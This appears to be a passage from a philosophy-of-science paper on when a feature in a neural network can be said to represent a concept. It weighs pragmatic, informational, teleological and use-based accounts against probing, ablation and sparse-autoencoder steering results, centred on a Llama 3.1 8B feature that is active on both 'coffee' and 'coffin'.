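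Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, reports that for Cao, whether a state is a representation depends on the explanatory context and on how scientists use the state. But Cao also sets two conditions that activity must meet to represent a variable. An experimenter has detected the activity and found that it correlates with a variable of interest, so her choices of what to measure and what to vary help determine which contents are candidates. However, if changes in the vehicle must also match the changes in content that the system's behaviour reflects, as Cao has held, the experimenter does not decide which candidate the activity represents.

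On this account, "F represents coffee" is true in the first laboratory's context if the feature's strength varies with whether the text is about coffee, and the model's output varies to match. The second laboratory would have to show something similar for spelling. If changing the feature never affected how the model handled words like "coffin", the second laboratory's claim would fail even though the feature correlated with the spelling. Both laboratories could be right, but only if the model's behaviour supported both claims.

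Sometimes two laboratories seem to disagree only because they use "represents" in different senses. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, whose co-authors include Cao, sort these senses into three levels:

| Level | What a state needs in order to represent coffee |
|---|---|
| Information | It carries information about coffee |
| Usable | Its information about coffee is relevant to the system's goals, in a format that later processing could use, or both |
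| Used | The system actually uses it |

At the first level, the coffee feature represents coffee, words beginning with "coff", and everything else it is informative about. One laboratory might show that a simple linear calculation can recover the topic of coffee from the activations, and another that the model never uses this information. The first could say that the activations represent coffee and the second that they don't, and both would be right, because they mean different things by "represent". Their disagreement therefore doesn't show that content depends on anyone's interests, and they could remove it by saying which meaning they intended.

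Baker and colleagues think each level suits different research, so they don't consider the later levels more correct. But they note that the first level gives us no way to identify misrepresentations. A researcher who uses "represents" at that level can avoid the dispute about content, but can't say that the feature misfires on coffins.

### Richmond's change of question

Richmond suggests that neuroscientists' explanations in terms of representations work because the notion of representation gives scientists something useful, and he asks what that is. He rejects the assumption that these explanations work by attributing a special property to part of the brain. He thinks philosophers usually start from that assumption and then try to define the property.

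He answers that it lets them use the structure of one domain as a model of another. Someone who found a computer on a beach and wanted to work out what it does might treat its electrical states as 1s and 0s and its parts as logic gates, and then predict that an input of 1 would produce an output of 0. Scholars have treated the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating the movements of the sun and moon, in much the same way. They use an irregularity in the moon's motion as a model of one of the device's parts, a pin that moves in a slot.

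When neuroscientists say that the brain's fusiform face area represents faces, they use a relation in the world, between an object's simple visual features and whether it is a face, to model how the brain gets from one state to another. The model will sometimes be wrong, as when someone sees a face in an electrical outlet. Calling this a misrepresentation marks it as a departure from the pattern that the model is meant to capture. Scientists can then ignore it, as they ignore flaws in a crystal, or study it if they think it will reveal how the system works.

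Richmond calls his approach methodological nominalism. He thinks we can understand explanations that appeal to representations without knowing about a property of being a representation, though he doesn't deny that there is one. He gives the example of an ecologist who explains a change in fish populations by a loss of trees. Biologists have no good definition of "fish" or "tree", but this doesn't undermine the explanation or make fish and trees unreal. Someone who stubs a toe on a tree has found something real without discovering what all trees have in common. Richmond therefore thinks that observing and manipulating neural representations supports realism about the representations, but not about a property they share.

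A researcher applying this method to the coffee feature might use the fact that the caffeine in coffee keeps people awake to predict that strengthening the feature will also strengthen features associated with sleeplessness. If predictions like this keep succeeding, it is useful to think of the feature as representing coffee. The second laboratory might find a model based on spelling more useful for its own question. Both models could be accurate, but that would not make all models equally good. Richmond mentions brain cells whose activity correlates with both a mouse's location and the direction it intends to turn. Researchers found that the correlation with intended direction arose only because mice tend to move to one side before they turn, which favours modelling the cells in terms of location.

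Richmond deliberately doesn't say what would make "F represents coffee" true. He points out that his account gives absurd results if we read it as a theory of representation. One person's hippocampus is an excellent model of another's, so everyone's hippocampus would represent everyone else's.

Richmond comes close to offering truth conditions, though. He says that when people debate whether the fusiform face area represents faces, we should understand them as debating which abilities it supports and how best to model it. If that is what "It represents faces" means, then whether the sentence is true depends partly on what we want to model, and he has a pragmatic theory of content after all. To avoid this, he has to treat his remark about the debate as advice about when to use the word "represents".

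Richmond also needs this distinction to answer critics such as Karen Neander and William Ramsey, who argue that deflationism reduces to one of two other views. If being a representation is a trivial status, deflationists have in effect denied that the brain represents anything. If it is a substantial status, they are realists with an unusual definition of representation. Richmond thinks he avoids both outcomes because he doesn't define the status at all, but that is true only as long as his advice about modelling doesn't amount to a definition.

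### Which accounts leave the researcher neutral

Egan says that her account "does not purport to offer a metaphysical theory of representation." She means that it covers only explanations of cognitive abilities and doesn't say what all representations have in common. Within those explanations, however, she does say what it takes for a state to function as a representation (a theory identifies it as a vehicle and assigns it a content) and what justifies the content it gets. She also rejects the view, held by most informational and teleological theorists, that tracking relations alone determine content. Her account is therefore a theory of representation in the sense that matters for the neutrality claim, and a researcher who adopts it is not neutral among such theories.

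The same goes for Cao, if her two conditions say what it is for activity to represent a variable. Hacohen (2024) classes both her account and Egan's as pragmatic theories. In *What are neural representations?*, Hacohen (2022) defends a pragmatic account of his own and explicitly presents it as a theory. On his account, to represent coffee is to have the function of tracking coffee, and a state's function depends on what researchers are trying to explain. So an account can let content vary with context and still be a theory of what content is.

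A researcher who takes no position on whether anything substantive connects a feature to what it represents can't use Egan's account to defend that neutrality. In her book, Egan argues that scientists who use content only as a gloss owe no philosophical explanation of it. This would answer Field's demand for an account of what connects a feature to coffee, but only if she is right that nothing substantive does.

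Richmond's approach gives the neutrality claim more support, provided that he is advising us on how to use "represents" and not defining it. It also helps with explanation, where neutrality seemed hardest to keep. A researcher can use the relations between cities, states and capitals to model how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from "Dallas" to "Austin", and test her model by switching on the California features. She doesn't need a theory of content for this, but her model's success won't refute a philosopher who thinks the network represents nothing.

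## Tests that turn the claim about a feature into measurements

Some researchers define representation by measurable results, so anyone with access to a network can check whether one of its features represents a concept such as coffee. Most of these definitions set one condition on when the feature is active and another on what happens when researchers alter it.

### Activity and functional role

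Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, says that part of a model represents a learned concept if it meets two conditions:

- Coactivation: The part is active when the model processes instances of the concept.
- Functional role: Removing or manipulating the part takes away or changes the role that the concept plays in the model's prediction.

For example, part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if removing it means the network can no longer solve ordinary addition problems.

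To express coactivation as a measurement, let $F = 1$ when the feature is active on a text and $C = 1$ when the text contains the concept. The condition requires $\Pr(F=1 \mid C=1)$ to be high. Taken literally, it would let through a feature that is active on every text, so $\Pr(F=1 \mid C=0)$ should also be low. For the functional role, researchers can compare the model's average score on tasks that call for the concept, $\bar M$, with its score once they have removed the feature, $\bar M_{-F}$. If the feature has the role, the score should fall:

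$$\bar M_{-F} < \bar M$$

Freiesleben thinks that individual units of image classifiers mostly fail these tests. He discusses network dissection, which compares the part of an image where a unit is most active with the part that people have marked as showing a concept. The score is the area the two parts share, divided by the total area they cover. The best examples reached only about 30 per cent, and the method's inventors counted a unit as matching a concept if it scored at least 4 per cent. In one network, they could link up to 37 units to "airplane". A later study found that removing units lowered performance on a class of images by about 8 per cent on average, though by 50 per cent in one extreme case.

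A weak result from a removal test shows that the network can work without the removed part, but that part may still contribute when it is present. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm. This doesn't follow, because the units might compensate for one another, in which case removing any one would make little difference but removing them all could make a large one.

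### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, devised tests for the three requirements mentioned earlier, which philosophers of cognitive science widely accept. A representation must carry information about a property, the system must use that information in a task, and it must be possible for the representation to misrepresent the property. Harding applies these requirements to the whole pattern of activations that a task produces, but we can also apply them to a single feature.

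Harding measures information in bits. If $Z$ is the property and $h$ the activation, the information that one carries about the other is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

Here $H(Z)$ is our uncertainty about the property before we see the activation, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Researchers can estimate the remaining uncertainty with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from the activation. The probe's expected loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a probe that does well on new inputs gives a lower bound on how much information the activations carry about the property.

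To test use, Harding asks what would happen if we reduced the information about the property and left the activation otherwise unchanged. If the network uses the information, its output should get worse. But nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the information, and a probe may read it differently. Harding therefore requires the intervention, $a$, to make every successful probe $g$ that could plausibly stand in for the later layers less certain:

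$$H\big(g(a(h))\big) > H\big(g(h)\big)$$

She suggests considering only linear probes that are no larger than they need to be, though she treats both restrictions as provisional.

It is also hard to leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Suppose a model has to choose between "wave" and "waves" to complete "The man with the children … at us". Erasing the information that "man" is singular might also erase the information that "children" is plural. If the model then chose the wrong verb, we wouldn't know which piece of information it had been using.

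Harding's example of misrepresentation is a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might suggest that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. According to Harding, a representation is incorrect if it leads the rest of the system to process the input as though it had a property it lacks. This definition makes the suggestion testable. When a probe labels "waltzes" a verb, the model's classification of the sentence should fit that label, and changing the activation so that the probe labels "waltzes" a noun should correct the classification.

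*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same requirements to a network that, as a step toward its answer, has to work out whether two inputs are the same. If the relevant part of the network treats two different inputs as the same, it is natural to say that this part misrepresents them, which may help explain a wrong answer by the network.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the requirement that a representation be able to misrepresent, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. It also objects to defining representation relative to a task, because this makes claims about representations less general. The second objection seems fair, since someone who says that a feature represents coffee usually means more than that it does so when the model answers quiz questions. Dropping the misrepresentation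 requirement is riskier, because a coffee feature could then pass every test even if nobody had any basis for calling its activity on coffins a mistake.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Neither definition requires the effect of removing a feature to be limited to the concept. If a model needed some feature to write any fluent sentence, removing it would ruin the model's answers about coffee along with everything else. The survey by Barez and colleagues recommends three scores that together deal with this problem. In simplified notation, they are

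$$\text{Necessity} = 1 - \frac{\bar M_{-F}}{\bar M} \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = \frac{\bar M_{F\,\text{only}}}{\bar M} \qquad \text{Specificity} = \frac{|s_B|}{\sum_{B'} |s_{B'}|}$$

Necessity is the share of the model's performance that disappears when researchers ablate the feature, which means replacing its activity with a reference value. If a model answers 80 per cent of questions about coffee correctly before ablation and 60 per cent after, the necessity score is 1 − 60/80, or 0.25.

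Sufficiency is the share of performance that remains when researchers keep the feature and ablate everything else. This measure suits a circuit, a group of components that carries out a whole task, better than a single feature. The Texas features could hardly produce "Austin" without the features for "capital", but that wouldn't show that they don't represent Texas.

Specificity compares an intervention's effect on the target behaviour, $s_B$, with the sum of its effects on that behaviour and a set of others. A feature that the model needs for all fluent writing would score high on necessity but low on specificity.

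Barez and colleagues advise comparing the results for necessity and sufficiency with those for random components of the same size. They concede that any threshold for success may lack a theoretical basis.

### An invented example

In an invented example, researchers collect 1,000 texts, 100 of which contain a certain concept. A feature is active on 90 of those 100 and on 30 of the other 900. When the researchers steer with the feature, the model starts to write about the concept on 60 per cent of prompts, compared with 10 per cent for a random direction of the same length.

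The feature is active on 90 per cent of the texts with the concept and about 3 per cent of those without it. Our uncertainty about whether a text contains the concept is initially 0.47 bits, and knowing whether the feature is active reduces it by 0.29 bits.

| Condition | What the invented figures show | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Coactivation (Freiesleben) | Active on 90% of texts with the concept and 3% of those without | Yes |
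| Functional role (Freiesleben) | Steering changes 60% of outputs, but nobody removed the feature | Only if adding the feature is enough |
| Information (Harding) | 0.29 of a possible 0.47 bits | Yes |
| Use (Harding) | Nobody tested whether a task suffers without the information | Unknown |
| Misrepresentation (Harding) | There are 30 possible errors, but no record of how the model treated them | Unknown |
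| Necessity | Nobody ablated the feature | Unknown |
| Sufficiency | Nobody ablated everything else | Unknown |
| Specificity | Nobody measured other behaviours | Unknown |

The figures clearly settle only two of the eight conditions. The comparison with a random direction shows that the effect depends on the direction of the change, not just its size. It doesn't show that the model relies on the feature when processing text about the concept, because steering adds the feature to prompts where it might otherwise have been inactive.

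The researchers could learn a lot more from the 30 texts on which the feature is active without the concept. If the model continues most of them as though the concept were present, and stops doing so when the researchers remove the feature, that would be good evidence that it uses the feature. It would also give the researchers a reason to call the activity a mistake. If the model continues all 30 texts normally, perhaps the later layers ignore the feature there, or perhaps the feature represents something broader than its label suggests.

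The choice of texts also matters. In this test, the feature's activity is a fairly reliable sign of the concept, since 90 of the 120 texts that activate the feature contain it. But outside a test set, the concept may well occur in only one text in a thousand. If the feature were still active at the same rates on texts with and without the concept, about 97 per cent of the texts that activated it would not contain the concept. We couldn't tell from these rates whether the feature would then be mostly wrong or would represent something else, because that depends on its content.

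### Meaning, evidence or replacement

A definition of this sort could give the meaning of "F represents C", specify what counts as evidence for it, or replace it with another claim.

If Freiesleben's definition gives the meaning of the claim, then a researcher who uses it has adopted a theory of representation. Informational theories rely on relations like coactivation, and use-based theories rely on relations like functional role. The meaning would also have to include thresholds. If network dissection had required an overlap of 5 per cent instead of 4, some units would no longer represent their concepts, even though the network would be the same.

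Harding doesn't intend her requirements to be used in this way. She describes them as building blocks that different theories of representation can adapt, not as a new theory or a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. She allows that researchers could in practice treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient in many experiments. The requirements are therefore most useful as evidence that a feature represents a concept, and we can still use the minimal reading to define what that claim means.

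But some assumption has to connect the evidence with the claim. An ablation, like the current in the monkey experiments, is evidence about content only if content depends partly on use. The theories also disagree about which results count as errors. As Harding notes, some teleological theorists usually deny that a state misrepresents when the system is working properly in an unusual environment. They might deny that the feature's activity on the 30 texts is misrepresentation, even if the model went on to write about the wrong thing.

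Researchers can avoid these assumptions by reporting only measurements, for example that the feature is active on 90 per cent of texts with the concept, and that adding it makes the model write about the concept on 60 per cent of prompts. Whether such a report is true doesn't depend on what representation is. *Position* recommends similar restraint about claims that a model represents refusal, its tendency to decline requests. If activations in a layer predict refusals, researchers may say that they can decode refusal from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there. If they change the activations and the model refuses more often, they may say that the intervention changes refusal under the tested conditions.

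A feature's activation rates and effects alone don't provide a standard for error, so researchers who want to call its activity on coffins a mistake still need the original claim that the feature represents a particular concept.

Freiesleben's definition is probably best understood as a replacement. He says he means representation in science, as when the variable $m$ in Newton's law of gravity represents mass, rather than mental representation. But physicists decided what $m$ stands for, and nobody decided this for a feature, so its content comes either from the researchers who interpret it, as Egan thinks, or from something else.

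### Steering and Hacking's electrons

Steering resembles the experiments that persuaded Hacking to believe in electrons. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* compares features to subatomic particles, since both are unseen things that researchers have to posit and discover. Drayson complained that Nanay's experimenters changed only the environment. Steering avoids this complaint because adding $\alpha\,d_j$ to an activation changes the proposed vehicle itself. Researchers can do this far more precisely than the neuroscientists who passed a current through a cluster of cells.

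Hacking's physicists identified electrons by their negative charge and knew that this property would lower the charge on the ball. When researchers steer with a direction labelled "coffee", the list of numbers $d_j$ and the weights of the later layers produce the effect. Changing the label to "tea" would not change the calculation or the output, so steering doesn't show that the direction is about coffee.

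Researchers could try to intervene on the content instead, for instance by retraining the later layers so that the coffee direction makes the model write about tea, while leaving the earlier layers alone. On a use-based theory, this would probably change what the direction represents, but on a simple informational theory it would not, because the direction would still be active on the same texts about coffee. Proponents of the two theories could agree about every weight and output in the retrained model and still disagree about whether the researchers had intervened on the content.

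*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model whose training data includes male doctors, but no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. One neuron causes the model to choose the masculine word for "the" in Spanish. The training data fits equally well with the neuron identifying doctors or identifying men. Researchers could confirm that the neuron affects the article by manipulating it, but they would need new cases, such as a man who isn't a doctor, to tell the two descriptions apart.

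Lee and colleagues add that interventions on features often affect several behaviours at once and have different effects on similar inputs. This weakens the comparison with Hacking's electron gun, which was persuasive because it changed the charge on the ball in a consistent direction.

### Features that detect but do not steer

Recent experiments suggest that a feature's activity and its influence often do not occur together, which makes definitions that combine them harder to use.

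Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, studied features in two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They sampled 100 features from each layer, or 2,600 in the smaller model and 4,200 in the larger. For each feature, they first used a method called the logit lens, which applies the model's final step directly to the feature's direction to see which words it favours. They kept the top 20 tokens and gave the feature two scores:

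- The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that also appear among the 20.
- The output score measures how much the feature promotes the 20 tokens when the researchers amplify it on the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

For the output score, they take the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens in the model's prediction. If its rank is $r$, its probability is $p$ and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, they calculate

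$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

with and without the intervention. The output score is the difference.

Features in early layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while features in late layers showed the reverse. Few features scored high on both. One early feature was active on forms of the word "primary". Steering with it at moderate strength had no effect, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school", as though continuing from "primary". A late feature that favoured forms of "hair" had an input score of zero, but steering with it at the right strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

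The researchers then steered with the features and counted how many of the 20 tokens appeared in each generated text. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Discarding features at random made no significant difference. The average for later layers alone was about 0.8, so choosing later layers didn't account for all of the improvement.

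This test somewhat favours the output score, because the score and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens. A fairer test is AxBench, a benchmark on which an earlier study had found SAEs poor at steering. It uses a language model to rate whether a text includes the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. Arad and colleagues report two- to threefold improvements over the earlier study's results after discarding features with low output scores. In their own runs, discarding these features raised the AxBench score by less, from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Asking the model in the prompt to include the concept scored about 1.07 at both layers in the earlier study.

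The finding that few features score high on both measures also needs careful interpretation, because the input score doesn't measure how well a feature detects a concept. A feature that was active on every mention of Texas and promoted "Austin" would get a low input score, since "Texas" and "Austin" are different tokens. Features in the middle layers had low scores on both measures, and some of them may well track concepts that neither score can reveal.

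Tan, He and colleagues (2026) measured detection more directly in *SAEScientist-Bench*. They gave AI agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filing, and had them search 131,072 features in one layer of Gemma 2 for the one that best matched each concept. They scored each chosen feature from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect) on how well it separated texts with the concept from similar and unrelated texts without it. On the same scale, the feature in the invented example would score about 87 if we considered only whether it was active. For steering, another language model rated the outputs from 0 to 4 for relevance to the concept. The steering score is the gain in this rating over the unsteered model or a random direction, whichever did better, as a percentage of the maximum rating of 4.

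| | Best agent | Reference features |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 92.91 | 98.92 |
| Steering | 31.47 | 57.75 |

The reference features came from public presets for steering or from selection by experts. The agents' picks nearly matched them at detection but fell far behind at steering. Tan and colleagues take this to show that a selective feature may still be poor for steering. That seems right, but the result is weaker evidence about the agents' abilities than the comparison suggests. While searching, the agents could see only how strongly features were active on texts they had written. They could not test a feature by steering with it, so they chose features for detection.

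Other studies also support choosing features for steering by their effects. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* reports that the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are not reliably the most effective for steering. On all three models tested in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), selecting features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token worked better than using Arad and colleagues' output score.

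When a feature's detection and steering results differ, the definitions lead to different conclusions about it. The early feature for "primary" seems to carry information about the word, so it probably meets Harding's first requirement. It might also meet her requirement of use, since a feature can help a model read a word without making the model write it, which steering alone would not show. The late feature for "hair" has a clear effect on the output, but its label should depend on whether we care more about the texts that activate it or the words it promotes. An informational theorist would start with the texts, and a use-based theorist with the words.

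### Interventions that work by an unused route

Even when detection and steering agree, an intervention can succeed for a misleading reason, as Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described in 2023. In an interchange test, researchers replace the part of an activation that lies along some direction with the corresponding part from another input. If the output changes to match the other input, the direction seems to carry the relevant information to the output. Makelov and colleagues argued that the intervention may instead have activated a normally inactive pathway.

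A toy network like theirs shows how this can happen. It takes a number $x$ and has three hidden units, with the values

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x)$$

It computes its output from the second and third units:

$$y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output is therefore always $x$, and the third unit alone produces it. The first unit carries the right information but isn't connected to the output, and the second is strongly connected to it but is always zero.

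Now consider a direction that combines the first two units equally. If the input is 2, the hidden values are $(2, 0, 2)$, and the part along this direction is $(1, 1, 0)$. For an input of 5, the corresponding part is $(2.5, 2.5, 0)$. If we exchange one for the other, the hidden values become

$$(2,0,2) - (1,1,0) + (2.5,2.5,0) = (3.5,\ 1.5,\ 2)$$

and the output is 2 × 1.5 + 2, which is 5. The direction has passed the interchange test perfectly, although neither of its units contributes anything when the network runs normally.

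A removal test is also misleading, because it makes the direction appear completely necessary. Removing the part along the direction leaves $(1, -1, 2)$, and the output falls to zero. But if we set the first two units to zero instead, the output stays at 2. Comparing the direction with a random one might not reveal the problem either, since most random directions would change the output by a different amount.

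Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also covers explanations that seem good. They also argued that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their interventions.

The toy network helps show why the two sides could disagree. We attributed the whole output to the third unit because we divided the activation into units. If we instead divide it into the part along the chosen direction and everything else, the first part contributes $x$ to the output and the rest contributes nothing. Both divisions add up to the same activation and the same output. There is a better case for treating the units as the network's real parts where the network applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately. Elsewhere, researchers need another reason to prefer one division over another, and an SAE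 may not provide one, since dictionaries can differ from one training run to the next.

Without settling this, researchers can check whether an intervention produces activations like those the network reaches on real inputs. In the toy network, the second unit is always zero, so an activation of $(3.5, 1.5, 2)$ never occurs unless someone intervenes. If an intervention produces an activation unlike any that the network reaches on real inputs, its success is evidence of what the network can be made to do, but only weak evidence of how it normally works. Steering at high strength runs the same risk, as the model that repeated "school" illustrates. Researchers can reduce the risk by keeping a feature within the range of strengths it has on ordinary text and checking that the rest of the activation also looks ordinary.

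## Which concept a feature represents

Researchers with good evidence that a network uses a feature still have to decide what the feature represents, and several answers may fit the same results. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Raphael Ronge, Markus Maier and Frederick Eberhardt describe a feature that might represent a drink or only a few letters.

### Repeating Anthropic's experiments

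In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had found millions of features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and had steered the model with some of them. Ronge and colleagues had no access to that model, so they tried to reproduce the main results on Llama 3.1 8B. They used labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini and a published set of SAEs, one for each of the model's 32 layers, with about a million features in total. They examined only a small number of these features closely and present their findings as examples.

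Their main example was feature 9463 in layer 18, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms". In a passage about a café, it was active on words such as "coffee" and "espresso", but not on "portafilter" or "ristretto". It was also active on German and Japanese translations of the passage. To test how specific the feature was, they wrote sixteen sentences in four groups, ranging from quantum physics to freshly ground Arabica beans. Its average and highest activity both rose from each group to the next.

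A coefficient set the strength of steering, and zero left the model unchanged. At a coefficient of 2, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with "coffee" instead of "a margarita". More abstract features could also steer the model. After researchers turned up a feature for regret and sadness, the model wrote that the best thing that ever happened to it was "the day I lost my sight".

Anthropic's basic results held up, but the labels were often a poor guide. More than 150 features have labels that mention coffee, and three of them, in layers 6, 19 and 29, share the label "references to coffee". At a coefficient of 5, the layer 6 feature made the model repeat "coffee" almost without forming sentences. The layer 19 feature made it write a fluent paragraph about coffee, and the layer 29 feature left the margarita in place.

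The researchers also compared five features in layer 18 whose labels all mention coffee. For each feature, they chose ten terms that fit its label, such as "barista" and "latte art" for the one about café culture, and measured how active all five features were on them. If the labels were accurate, each set of terms should have activated its own feature most. On their rescaled figures, only two of the five sets did.

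Steering with a feature sometimes produced a related concept instead of the feature's own. The unsteered model named baseball as its favourite sport. A tennis feature changed this to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A feature for the effects of coffee on health produced coffee at 5 but hot tea at 6. A feature for pigeons changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, and no coefficient tested produced a pigeon.

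Some of this may be chance, because each result is a single short continuation, sampled with some randomness. Even the unsteered model continued the prompt about drinks in two different ways in different parts of the study. The detour through soccer would be stronger evidence if it had appeared in most of a hundred runs.

### Coffee, coffins and "coff"

The feature that is active on coffins is in layer 29. In a text about coffee shops and funerals, it was active on the token "coff" in both "coffeeshop" and "coffin". The study's descriptions of the feature differ slightly. The main text describes it as active on coffee terms as well, but an appendix reports no such activity on the passage about the café, which includes the word "coffee", and notes that "coffee" is a single token for the model.

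The researchers then steered the model with this feature. Without steering, the model completed "He told me that, at the funeral, five people lowered the" with "coffin". When they turned the feature down to −20, it wrote "casket" instead and continued describing the burial. On the prompt about drinks, small increases in the feature had little effect, but at 10 the model answered "coffee".

If the appendix is right about the activity, three possible contents compare as follows:

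| The feature represents | Active on "coffin" | Inactive on "coffee" | Turned down, "casket" replaces "coffin" | Turned up, "coffee" replaces "a margarita" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Error | Miss | Unexpected | Expected |
| The token "coff" | Correct | Correct | Expected | Unexpected |
| Words beginning with "coff" | Correct | Miss | Expected | Expected |

Ronge and colleagues conclude that the feature refers to the token "coff", not to coffee or coffins. This content fits the feature's activity best. But the third content fits the steering better, assuming that the model wrote "coffee" as a single token, because that token is different from "coff".

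The prompt about drinks is also a weak test, because the model is unlikely to write about coffins in response to it, whatever the feature represents. Turning the feature up on the prompt about the funeral would be more informative. If the model then wrote that the mourners lowered the coffee into the grave, that would be strong evidence that the feature represents coffee.

The researchers tried two prompts with a feature whose label concerns the word "Morocco". The feature was also active on words like "morsel" and "morals". Turning it up changed the model's example of a North African country from Algeria to Morocco, as the label would suggest. But on the prompt "My day starts", it made the model write about the morning, without mentioning Morocco. A label about spelling predicts both results, although the second is not very surprising, because "in the morning" is an ordinary way to continue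 that prompt.

The disquotational reading doesn't help us choose between such contents. It gives truth conditions for both the claim that the feature represents coffee and the claim that it represents words beginning with "coff", and a researcher can accept these conditions whatever she thinks the feature represents. Similarly, someone in a room without windows can accept that "It is raining" is true if and only if it is raining, without knowing whether it is.

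The accuracy-condition reading settles whether the activity on "coffin" is an error, but only after someone has proposed a content. A researcher might hope to work backwards by choosing the content with the fewest errors. For a feature $F$ and a proposed content $C$, the error rate would be

$$E(C) = \Pr(C \text{ is absent} \mid F \text{ is active})$$

"Coffee" has a higher error rate than "coff", because some of the texts that activate the feature are about coffins. But "text of any kind" and "whatever activates $F$" both have an error rate of zero. Counting misses as well would exclude "text of any kind" but not "whatever activates $F$". To exclude both, she needs a rule about which contents are eligible, and such a rule would be part of a theory of representation.

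### Four theories and one coffin

On an informational theory, a feature represents what its activity reliably indicates. When this feature is active, the text almost certainly contains the letters "coff" but may not mention coffee. So the feature represents the letters, and its activity on "coffin" is not an error. Considering only normal conditions wouldn't change this, because a text on funerals is a normal input. The theorist still has to decide how far back along the causal chain to look, since the same activity indicates a token in the model's input, some letters on a web page and, less reliably, a writer who was thinking about coffee.

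A teleological theorist needs to know why training produced the direction, which the study did not investigate. Training rewards a language model for predicting the next token, and the direction might have helped by keeping track of the unfinished word "coff". In that case, the feature represents the unfinished word, and its activity on "coffin" is correct. But perhaps the direction helped because most texts containing "coff" were about coffee, and expecting more about coffee improved the model's predictions. Then the feature represents coffee, and its activity on "coffin" is an error that was too rare for training to remove. The feature would be active on the same text in both cases.

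A feature can represent something other than tokens even though the model is trained on tokens. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a model learns to distinguish between inputs only if the distinction helps it predict its output, and a distinction between the Golden Gate Bridge and the Brooklyn Bridge may help. Similarly, philosophers say that a frog's state represents flies, although natural selection favours frogs only for surviving and reproducing.

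A structural theorist would decide what the direction represents by its relations to other directions, since its activity on "coffin" is not enough to tell. The direction would represent coffee if its relations to the directions for espresso, tea and caffeine mirrored coffee's relations to those things, and letters if it belonged to an orderly arrangement of directions for the beginnings of words.

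On a structural theory, a feature's content could also depend on what else the network has learned. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, illustrates this with names for colours. When one language has more colour words than another, the boundaries of the colours that both languages name also differ. Räz suggests that concepts in a network may similarly depend on one another, because they compete for limited space, though he admits that the analogy is loose.

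A use-based theorist would start with the feature's effects. Turning the feature down removed the word "coffin" but not the burial, so the feature seems to affect which word the model writes more than what it writes about. The study also gives no sign that the model treats coffins as a drink when the feature is active, which Harding's definition of misrepresentation would require. Turning the feature up produced whole paragraphs about the taste and health benefits of coffee, but the model would probably have continued like that anyway once it had written "coffee".

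On this evidence, the informational and use-based theorists would probably both choose letters, but for different reasons. The teleological theorist could choose either concept, and the structural theorist would need more data to decide.

The theories differ more over one of the five features in layer 18, labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". It is active after words such as "cup of" and "drank", even in "cup of poison", but not on "coffee" alone. When the researchers turned it up, the model named a glass of cold water as its favourite drink at strength 5 and a glass of wine at strength 10, but it never named coffee.

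An informational theorist would say that this feature represents whatever someone is drinking, and that it is accurate on "cup of poison". A use-based theorist who relied on the steering would say that it represents something closer to wine, or drinks that people enjoy, and that it misrepresents the poison. More records of the feature's activity wouldn't resolve their disagreement, which is about how much the activity matters compared with the effects.

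This is the hardest argument against neutrality to answer. The researcher can't finish the sentence "This feature represents …" without deciding which facts matter more, even though she isn't trying to explain the model's behaviour or justify a claim to a sceptic.

### Vague contents, rough fits and better experiments

She could leave the content vague in borderline cases, just as we use "bald" without knowing exactly how many hairs a bald person can have. The main coffee feature is active on "espresso" but not on "ristretto", and it would be unreasonable to ask for an exact boundary before accepting that it represents coffee. But a coffin isn't a borderline case of coffee. She can include coffins in the content of the layer 29 feature, but then she can no longer call its activity there a mistake, and if she excludes them, she still disagrees with anyone who thinks the feature represents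 letters.

Alternatively, she could claim only an approximate fit. Freiesleben remarks that models usually represent things only approximately. This seems right, but an approximation has to approximate something, and the layer 29 feature fits coffee roughly and "coff" more closely.

Freiesleben also points out that people can learn a concept more or less well, as when a child can add positive numbers but not negative ones. We naturally say she has partly learned addition, because we know what her teacher was trying to teach her. Without a teacher, we might just as well say she has fully learned an operation that applies only to positive numbers. Nobody was trying to teach Llama about coffee, so we can't use a teacher's intentions to decide that its feature represents coffee poorly.

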